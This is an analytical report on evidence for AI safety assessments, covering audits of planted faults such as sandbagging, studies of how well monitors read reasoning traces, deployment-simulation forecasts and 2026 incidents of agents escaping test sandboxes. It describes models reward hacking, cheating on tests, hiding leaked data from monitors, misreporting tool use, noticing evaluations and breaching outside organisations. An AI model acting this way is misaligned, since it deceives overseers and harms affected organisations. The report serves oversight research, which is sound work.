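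The models in that study had about one billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food only loosely resembles deception. But if small changes in training can more than halve a tool's success rate, a benchmark that uses only one training method is weak evidence of how the tool will perform on a fault that arose by accident.

Planted faults can also be too hard to find, because the training that plants them may damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined models from Zhong and colleagues' study that had learned to give no explanation. Their chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method, much of the damage disappeared. The logit lens, a tool that reads a model's activations, improved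 more at revealing a model's rule when that model's general abilities recovered more. Some of the tool's failures may therefore have been due to damaged models, which weakens one of the negative results for white-box tools.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues' study. The logit lens did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The two studies suggest opposite corrections to past results, because intensive training on one behaviour can leave an unnatural trace that helps the auditor, while damage to the model can obscure the evidence. A researcher can't tell which way a given experiment is biased without measuring both.

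The direction is also uncertain for sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to reason about it and auditors had no written plan to find. A model that sandbagged to achieve some goal might be easier to catch because it revealed this in its reasoning, or harder to catch because it adapted to the auditors' methods. Training on one correct answer, the most successful method in the game, might fail against such a model.

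Defenders of planted faults can reply that researchers often have no alternative, because nobody has a collection of real models with confirmed hidden objectives. Zhong and colleagues add that negative results are informative even in simplified conditions, because a tool that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to solve a hard one. This argument holds only if the simplified problem really is easier, and the findings about damaged models cast doubt on that.

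Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on faults planted by many methods, and matching and reporting the strength of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues would also check that each model remains as capable and natural as the original. Such a test would help rank sources if it found an order that holds across training methods. AuditBench, which used four combinations of training methods, did not find one. Scaffolded text completion had a large advantage on document-trained models but almost none on the hardest conversation-trained ones.

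## Experiments that withhold a model's reasoning

AuditBench compared a dozen tools but could not test their combinations. Experiments on reasoning traces are simpler because they vary a single information source. In these experiments, a monitor model reads a record of what an AI agent did and judges whether the agent misbehaved. Researchers show the monitor the agent's actions, its reasoning trace or both, and check the monitor's judgements against ground truth.

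### How the comparison works

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the usual three conditions, in which every monitor sees the task. An action-only monitor also sees the agent's tool calls, their results and its final answer. A reasoning-only monitor sees the reasoning trace instead, and a full-context monitor sees everything. The trace's marginal value is the full-context score minus the action-only score, and the actions' marginal value is the full-context score minus the reasoning-only score. To calculate either source's stand-alone value, researchers also need the fourth cell of this two-by-two factorial design, a monitor that sees only the task.

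The same monitor judges the same episodes in all three conditions, so a difference in scores can't come from one condition having easier episodes.

Baker and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known early comparison. They looked for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a monitor that read the agent's reasoning did better than one that saw only its actions. A plausible reason it gives is that a log of commands and edits may show an invalid action without showing whether the agent knowingly exploited the flaw. The result may not hold for other models, tasks or kinds of reward hacking.

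### Three kinds of test and one score

In December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, extended the comparison to many more tasks. Monitorability is how well a monitor can judge some property of an agent's behaviour from the material it sees. In the paper's intervention tests, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer. Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems, and the monitor identifies the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor tries to detect a property of the output that researchers can measure directly, such as whether the agent cheated. Outcome-property tests are the most relevant to a safety assessment, because a model could do badly on the other two kinds just by leaving out harmless steps.

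The score combines sensitivity, the share of true cases that the monitor flags, with specificity, the share of other cases that it does not flag. Guan and colleagues use g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of the two, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes more simply as their product. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

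This score gives misses and false alarms equal weight, regardless of how much harm each does. In the release example, the evaluation would score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the telemetry 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Yet at a delay cost of 40, only the telemetry had any value. An assessor who knows how harmful each kind of error is should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity separately.

Another difficulty with intervention tests is that nobody can observe what the model would have answered on the same occasion without the hint, so researchers sample many answers with and without it. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without. The hint then accounts for at least (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 75% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 75% of them therefore gets the maximum score for sensitivity, even if it flagged the wrong ones, because the test can't identify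 which answers the hint caused.

With a small sample, a hint that has no effect will appear to have one about half the time. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that this distorted a result in their original paper, where monitorability on a sandbagging test seemed to fall late in one training run. By then the hints had almost stopped affecting the model's answers, so the monitor was penalised for missing sandbagging that had not occurred. The corrected method uses 60% of the samples to pick questions where the hint clearly affects the answer and the other 40% to score the monitor. Late in the run, too few questions pass this filter for the researchers to report a score.

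The main finding in December 2025 was that monitors given a model's reasoning, with or without its actions, did substantially better than monitors given only its actions. Longer reasoning traces also generally made monitoring easier. OpenAI found the same pattern when it ran the tests on Astra.

A reasoning trace can be useful even if it is incomplete. If a model does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the working. OpenAI expects actions alone to expose many kinds of highly destructive behaviour. The trace matters more when an action could have an innocent explanation, as with a wrong answer on a test of dangerous skills.

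### How an average can hide an essential source

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, June 2026) seems to contradict this finding. The researchers had OpenAI models answer prompts from public chat logs, used a judge model to grade the answers for 19 kinds of fault, and compared the resulting fault rates with those in real use. They then repeated the grading without showing the judge the reasoning traces, though it could still see tool calls and final answers. The mean error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

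However, the error roughly tripled for one fault, concealed uncertainty, where a model's reasoning shows doubt about an answer that the model presents confidently. A judge needs to see both the reasoning and the answer to identify this mismatch. By contrast, 11 of the 19 faults are kinds of disallowed content, such as hateful or violent material, which a judge can usually find in the answer.

A mean over many faults hides such a loss. If the error for one of 19 faults triples and the others stay the same, the geometric mean rises by only 6%, from 3.6 to 3.8, say. An assessor who saw only the mean might reasonably decide that traces weren't worth negotiating for. That would be a mistake if the safety assessment depended on whether the model is honest about its doubts, as it might for a model that gives medical advice.

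The study also measured rates, while Guan and colleagues tested judgements about particular answers or episodes. A judge can estimate a rate accurately while getting many individual cases wrong. Suppose 1% of answers have a fault, and a judge catches half of these but wrongly flags 0.5% of the sound answers. It would flag about 1% of answers, matching the true rate, but about half of those flags would be wrong. Removing the trace could therefore make an estimate of how common a fault is only slightly less accurate, but make an investigation of one incident much less accurate.

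Some measurements require access to a model's reasoning traces. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, counted how often Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. At one high reasoning setting, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI, Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the traces of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

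### Why the value of a trace changes

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had a model grade reasoning traces for legibility, meaning that a person can follow them, and coverage, meaning that they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer. All five models they tested scored above 95% on both measures, so the traces looked very informative. The researchers used only hard problems that the models had solved, arguing that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard enough problem. They did not test models that were trying to mislead the reader.

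That argument covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without writing anything down. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that, without a reasoning trace, Astra may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease" in what the model's traces reveal. Averaged over the tests, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the reasoning-only monitor for most trace lengths and with the full-context monitor for most output lengths, but higher with the action-only monitor. Adding the trace to the actions therefore improved the monitor's score less for Astra than for Sol.

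Most of the decline came from shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty, and the gap mostly closed at longer lengths. But in two tests, Astra's traces were less revealing than Sol's even at the same length. In one of these, based on health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in the trace appeared unrelated to that opinion.

The improvement in the action-only score is partly misleading. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Astra usually put them in obvious encoded comments, while Sol hid them in acrostics and image captions. Astra was easier to catch because it hid the figures less skilfully. OpenAI points out that it was no less inclined to hide them.

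The better single source can also depend on whether the model is trying to hide something. Most of the tests above did not instruct the model to hide anything. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out secret sabotage during a coding task, monitors given its actions did significantly better than monitors given only its reasoning.

An estimate of how much reasoning traces add for one model may therefore not hold for the next. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators, including how well their monitors detect misbehaviour. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none publishes all four.

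### The effect of a model's architecture

One possible reason that Astra's traces are less revealing is that it reportedly uses a looped architecture, which applies the same layers of the network several times for each word. This lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

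*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested this explanation on two small open models with an adjustable number of loops. Each question came with a cue, and the monitor judged whether the model acknowledged using it in the trace. The table shows the smaller model's scores when it was prompted not to mention the cue.

| Task | 4 loops (the default) | 8 loops |
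|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the number of loops made little difference to what the traces revealed. The models solved most tasks about as well with more loops, so poorer performance does not explain the declines. However, looped models overall were no less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The experiment is good evidence that extra loops can make some traces less revealing when a model is told to conceal something, but weak evidence about Astra. The tested models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the score counted missed cases but not false alarms.

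### Training that hides or reveals reasoning

Training can make reasoning traces less informative, whatever the model's architecture. If developers reward a model for avoiding a monitor's alarms, it may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes this happening with agents that kept exploiting their tests, and recommends keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward.

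A flawed reward can have a similar effect even if it doesn't depend on the monitor. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models learned to exploit such a reward while their traces described compliance or shrank to a few uninformative phrases. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised g-mean² by only about 0.1, because the traces lacked the evidence it needed. AuditBench's agent, by contrast, often had good evidence and failed to use it.

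Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse such damage in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Their method rewards a trace if the model's output is more probable after that trace than after other traces for the same task. A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, so a second term penalises it for changing which outputs follow from a given trace. Neither term uses a monitor's verdict, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

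Training a model to reason more briefly made its traces less monitorable, and the method recovered part of that loss. On one set of science questions, it restored 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it restored only 24% of the lost monitorability.

The researchers also trained a small coding model to cheat on its tests and hide the cheating from a monitor. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating solutions and 2.9% of the others, so a flag was slight evidence that a solution did not cheat. The table shows how further training changed these rates.

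| Training | Cheating solutions | Share of cheating flagged | Share of other solutions flagged | g-mean² | Likelihood ratio of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Without the penalty | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| With the penalty | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 | 9.6 |

The version without the penalty is more monitorable by g-mean², calculated here from the average rates. But an alarm from the version with the penalty is much stronger evidence of cheating, which matters more if each alarm triggers an expensive investigation. These figures come from a few training runs of one small model with one monitor. Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge that no training objective can rule out a model learning to write revealing traces while keeping the ability to conceal its reasoning.

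## Forecasts of behaviour after release, checked against real use

Most of the experiments so far scored auditors and monitors on faults that researchers had planted or provoked, which may not resemble faults that arise by accident. A forecast about real use avoids this problem. The developer predicts how often a new model will show some fault, releases the model, and then counts how often the fault occurs. This count measures how the model behaves with its users, which is what the release decision was about. If the developer records the forecast before release, they also can't adjust it to fit the result.

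The count of behaviour in real use comes too late to inform the release decision, but it shows which of the sources available before release were reliable, so the next assessor can use the better ones.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compare forecasts of how OpenAI's models will behave after release with how the models behave in real use. They argue that most evaluations provide limited evidence about how often a fault will occur in use, and they propose Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI introduced in June 2026, as an alternative.

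### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers start from recent conversations between users and the current model. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, for instance, they gave it users' conversations with GPT-5.2.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers add any it finds to their list, write a grading prompt for each kind, and freeze the prompts. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that the grader flags. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model. They check whether the list missed an important kind, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was.

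Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as hate, and the others included lying about tool results. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, did all the grading.

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying details. They left out enterprise customers, software built on OpenAI's models, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The measured rates therefore describe ordinary chat and may be quite wrong for a company that uses the same model to process documents.

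### Simulation against two cheaper forecasts

OpenAI already had two other sources that could have predicted GPT-5.4's faults. One was its set of challenging prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other was the previous model's fault rate, assuming it would not change. A developer that already measures fault rates in its telemetry needs no extra work to make this second forecast.

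The table shows five of the 20 faults, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2's rate in use | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation did best at predicting lying about tools. The rate tripled, and simulation predicted this almost exactly, while a forecast that assumed the old rate would hold would have been wrong by a factor of three. The two forecasts were equally good for violence, where the rate barely changed. For fabricated facts and calculator hacking (explained below), simulation predicted a large fall, but the rates rose.

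Challenging prompts exist for nine kinds of disallowed content, so across three releases they can be compared with simulation on 27 changes in rate. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

The gap is less impressive than it looks, because three of the six cases that the challenging prompts got wrong concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores tied, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as an error. Without extremism, simulation gets nine of ten cases right and the prompts get seven. Still, the ties reveal a weakness in the prompts, because a test that every model passes can't detect a change, and extremist content in real use rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

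On the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the prompts were right nine times. Over all 27 changes, simulation was right 20 times, or 74%. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gave the method's accuracy in predicting error trends as 92%, which is the figure for the 13 large changes alone.

Predicting a rate is harder than predicting a direction. Failures are far more common on the challenging prompts than in use, so the prompts don't give a rate directly. Williams and colleagues estimated the rate in use by fitting a line, for each fault, through the results of three earlier models. Three points are few for fitting a line, so some of the error may come from the conversion rather than the prompts. Simulation gave a better forecast than the challenging prompts for six of the nine faults.

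Simulation scored better than the old rate on 11 of the 20 faults, but worse on average. The planned statistical test gave p = 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce an average at least this favourable to simulation about two times in three. The study therefore provides no evidence that simulation is better overall than assuming the old rate will not change.

That average depends heavily on a few faults. The test used a version of the logarithmic score, which here gives much more weight to common faults than to rare ones. Simulation's deficit on fabricated facts was larger than its total deficit, so it would have come out ahead if the test had left out that fault.

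### Where new data adds most

The result depends on how much a fault's rate changed. Simulation came closer than the old rate to the rate in real use for eight of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. When little has changed, the old rate is already a good forecast, and a simulation has errors of its own. New data therefore adds most where the system has changed.

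An assessor can't apply this rule directly, because they don't know which faults changed until after release. Simulation doesn't reliably predict which ones will change. Going by the published rates, it forecast a change of at least 1.5 times for eight faults, but its forecasts were more accurate than the old rates for only four of them. The assessor needs some other reason to expect a change, such as a new tool or training aimed at the fault.

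The study also compares the sources only as alternatives, but their marginal value depends on what they achieve together. A rough calculation from the published rates gives simulation a typical error factor of 1.75 and the old rate 1.80 (geometric means over the 20 faults, where a factor of 2 means the forecast was half or double the real rate). Averaging the two forecasts lowers the error only to 1.74. For 16 of the 20 faults, the forecasts were both too high or both too low, perhaps because both rely on conversations with GPT-5.2, so their errors seldom cancelled out. A better combination might use simulation only for faults where it had been accurate before.

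### When the researchers fixed their forecasts

The results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, since those models were already in use when the researchers made the forecasts. GPT-5.4 is the stricter test. Williams and colleagues publicly registered forecasts for it on 6 March 2026, before its release. However, after release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They also found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods after seeing the outcomes.

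| Version of the analysis | Simulation better than the old rate | p | Simulation better than challenging prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 faults | 0.64 | 7 of 9 faults | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 faults | 0.20 | 8 of 9 faults | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 faults | 0.66 | 6 of 9 faults | 0.047 |

Both corrections made simulation look worse, which is a good reason to believe the researchers reported their results honestly. One fixed a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The researchers also acknowledge that the final comparison with the challenging prompts no longer counts as confirming a prediction made in advance.

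The first row matters most for a release decision because it covers the only forecasts that existed when OpenAI had to decide. Those forecasts did not clearly beat either alternative, but they came from an early version of the simulation, and later releases can start from the improved version.

### The sources of error

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times across all its forecasts. One of the largest errors was in the forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, which was 21 times too low and also had the wrong direction. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

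The forecast could differ from the real rate because of the test environment or because it used GPT-5.2's conversations. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on its own conversations after release. Any difference between this rerun and the real rate must come from the test environment, such as a browser tool that doesn't work quite as it does in ChatGPT. The difference between the rerun and the original forecast shows the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations. The two errors can partly cancel out.

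Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and real use. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that used to serve users, which they have since addressed. This is encouraging, because fixing software is easier than predicting what users will ask. But all four models belong to one series and have similar features. A model with quite new abilities might attract different requests, and replaying old conversations would not show how it handled them.

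A developer can also check the environment before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known rates. OpenAI did this for a later model, and the replayed rates for GPT-5.4 differed enough from the real ones that the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method "still experimental" and warns of significant biases in some estimates. An assessor cannot tell how large these biases are from the forecast alone, so the replay of the old model is worth requesting too.

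The age of the conversations may matter too. For the median fault, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those weeks, which may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues still think they should probably have used only the most recent conversations instead of a long window.

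### Finding a fault that nobody was tracking

GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI named calculator hacking. The model used its browser tool as a calculator but acted as if it had searched the web, probably because training had rewarded searching. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release with older conversations, the automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI would have known about it before release.

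A rate forecast could not have done this, because it can only estimate how often an already identified fault occurs. The challenging prompts couldn't have done it reliably either, since OpenAI selects them from earlier models' failures. This may be the strongest argument for simulation as an additional source, but it rests on one fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about when they ran the test.

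The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of some 700,000 real conversations found none. A fault at that rate should appear about 20 times in the sample, and almost certainly at least ten times. The audit therefore supports the forecast only if it would detect a fault that appears ten times. AuditBench gives some reason to doubt this, since its agent often overlooked evidence that its own tools had produced.

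### Whether the model can tell

Simulated conversations also look less like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of traditional tests. It mostly recognised the traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions.

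Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and servers outside the conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. At first, when a judge was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the tool simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood on that date, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services, the judge chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is about what guessing would produce.

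This realism may not last as models improve. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and the judge picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. These two figures aren't strictly comparable because several models produced the original traffic, and OpenAI considers the judge's choices more informative. Even so, the advantage over traditional tests looks smaller for Astra than for GPT-5.2.

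### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has recent conversations to replay. Sheahan and Carroll instead used public chat logs from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. The study used about 100,000 of these conversations and five recent OpenAI models.

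The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. Some of the faults are thousands of times more common than others, so forecasts this imprecise still roughly show which faults are common and which are rare. The old conversations also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did, even though they predate that model by more than a year.

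WildChat is less good at comparing models. Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would do better on a given fault, and the predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations.

The forecasts are much worse for faults connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for six such faults as for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with an overall average error of three, since six errors that large among 19 faults would normally push the average well above three. It is plausible, however, that errors are larger for these faults, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the study contain no more than two user messages,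 and people in 2023 rarely asked a chatbot to carry out long tasks with tools.

An outside assessor can therefore use WildChat to screen a model for common chat faults. If the developer withholds reasoning traces, the further loss of accuracy is small on average. The assessor shouldn't use WildChat to judge a coding agent, and can't check the resulting forecast because the real rates are private.

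An outside assessor may do better to ask the developer for the previous model's measured rates. These are totals, so they don't reveal anyone's conversations, and for GPT-5.4 they predicted the new rates about as well as OpenAI's full simulation did. For faults the developer already tracks, a table of 20 numbers could be more useful to the assessor than 100,000 replayed conversations. The assessor would still have to trust the developer's grader.

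### One grader for the forecast and the outcome

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated replies and the real ones. This was a sensible choice for testing the simulation, because using different graders would have added a difference unrelated to the conversations. But it means the study can't detect errors the grader makes on both sets of replies.

Suppose a fault occurs in 100 of every 100,000 replies from both the old model and the new one. The grader catches 80% of cases in the old model but only 40% in the new one, because the new model's reasoning reveals less. The measured rate in use falls from 80 to 40 per 100,000. A perfect simulation would forecast 40 and the check after release would also find 40, so the developer would report that it had accurately predicted an improvement, even though the true rate had not changed.

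This could plausibly happen, since Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's and the graders for misaligned behaviour read the reasoning. After examining GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that a sharp drop in undesirable behaviour in future models could increase its concern, because the models might have learned to evade detection. Shared errors can also make graders report misbehaviour that didn't happen. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations led its grader to flag facts as fabricated when they weren't, and that this affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently.

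People could grade some of the conversations independently, but finding rare faults this way takes a lot of work. If a fault occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 random replies to find one case. Testing the grader on known cases takes less work. OpenAI ran its monitor for coding agents repeatedly on 21 real transcripts of severe misbehaviour, and it caught 97.6%. When OpenAI removed the description of the relevant kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of severe cases as severe. People had already found the misbehaviour in these 21 transcripts, so the monitor may do worse on cases that nobody has noticed.

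A grader may also favour its own company's models. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model judge WildChat replies from 15 models made by four companies, and they acknowledge that it may have been "marking its own homework". A second judge ranked the models almost identically, but it was also an OpenAI model, so its agreement does little to answer the objection. A competitor's model would have been a better test.

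The same concern applies to the whole study, because OpenAI staff developed the method, ran it on OpenAI's models and conversations, and measured its success. They reported a failed main hypothesis and a 21-fold error, which makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely. But no independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026, and one would be difficult without another developer's cooperation.

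### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish results from the method, piloting representative prompts in its system card for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In the GPT-5.5 card in April, it forecast that about 0.056% of the model's replies would potentially violate the harassment policy. That figure does not account for filters and other safeguards outside the model, so OpenAI expects the rate in use to be lower. A lower rate would therefore neither confirm nor refute the forecast unless OpenAI also reported how much the safeguards had blocked.

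Many of the misbehaviours in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card came from deployment simulation, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. For Astra, OpenAI published a comparison instead of a forecast. In the replayed coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as severe, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be chance, and it persisted when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned being tested. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts appear to have had a published check against later use, so readers of the newer cards can't tell whether the method has become more accurate.

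### Common faults and rare catastrophes

Even a perfect record on these 20 faults would be weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. Like a benchmark, a simulation usually misses rare faults, and OpenAI doesn't expect this one to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting the measured rate for the oversampling. That would help with rare faults that old conversations can trigger, but not with dangers from a new ability that nobody has yet asked a model to use.

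Tests of extreme situations fill some of this gap. According to OpenAI's Astra card, the UK AI Security Institute put the model in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When Astra wasn't told whether the internet was off limits, it took malicious actions outside the task, such as attacking open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In the replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in only 0.06% of runs.

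The two figures don't conflict, because the institute chose a situation that ordinary staff rarely create. Its test estimates how Astra behaves in that situation, though Astra often suspected a simulation and might act differently in a real situation. Records of ordinary use can show how often the situation arises. An assessor needs both to estimate how often the harm will occur, so the two sources complement each other here.

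## What incident records and inside access have revealed

Forecasts and tests mostly cover faults that people have thought to look for. Incident records also include faults that nobody expected, because they begin with something that went wrong. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. The published accounts include enough dates to show which source revealed each breach and which might have revealed it sooner.

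### How the breaches came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in search of answers to a cybersecurity test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the breach to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, five days after the breach began. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised the alert that led to the agents, and OpenAI identified them as the likely intruders the next day, nine days after the breach began.

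OpenAI made the connection by comparing records with Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on a third company's platform. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face knew which credentials an intruder had taken and OpenAI knew which ones its agents had held, so their records were complementary, and matching them linked two separate investigations.

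OpenAI had received warnings well before this. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note for other agents on a server meant for distributing software packages. Other agents added their own, and by about 26 May an internal team had noticed these messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

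After the server failed, a second alert on 5 July led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, tightened its controls and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The internal team's observation came about six and a half weeks before the breach, the June alert two weeks before, and the July alert six days before.

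Reasoning traces could also have provided a warning. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. When it reviewed traces from the training runs, it found that cheating and probing of the surrounding infrastructure had increased during training, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. Until that review, OpenAI had focused its trace monitoring on coding agents used by its own staff.

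Anthropic's breaches took longer to discover. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of security tests, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems from test environments run by other companies. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the misconfigured tests back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July.

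A similar mistake affected OpenAI's test with a company called Irregular. The test environment was supposed to be isolated but had internet access, and an OpenAI model attacked a real website that had the same address as a fictional target. OpenAI reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the boundaries of a test. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to one problem in one test scenario, so several entries in an incident log may come from a single fault.

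The last column of the table below relies on hindsight, and its entry for Anthropic is an inference from the cause of the breaches.

| Case | What first revealed it | Delay | What might have revealed it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave one another notes (from 12 May) | Observation by an internal team | About two weeks | Monitoring of reasoning traces during training |
| OpenAI's agents take control of a server (from 26 June) | A security alert | One day, but nine days until responders saw the full extent | A fuller investigation of the first alert |
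| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face (11–13 July) | Hugging Face's own investigation | Five days to disclosure, and nine until OpenAI identified its agents | Monitoring of reasoning traces during tests |
| Anthropic's models reach real systems (from April) | A review of old test runs | Up to four months to disclosure | A check that the test environments were isolated |

### What the delays show about each source

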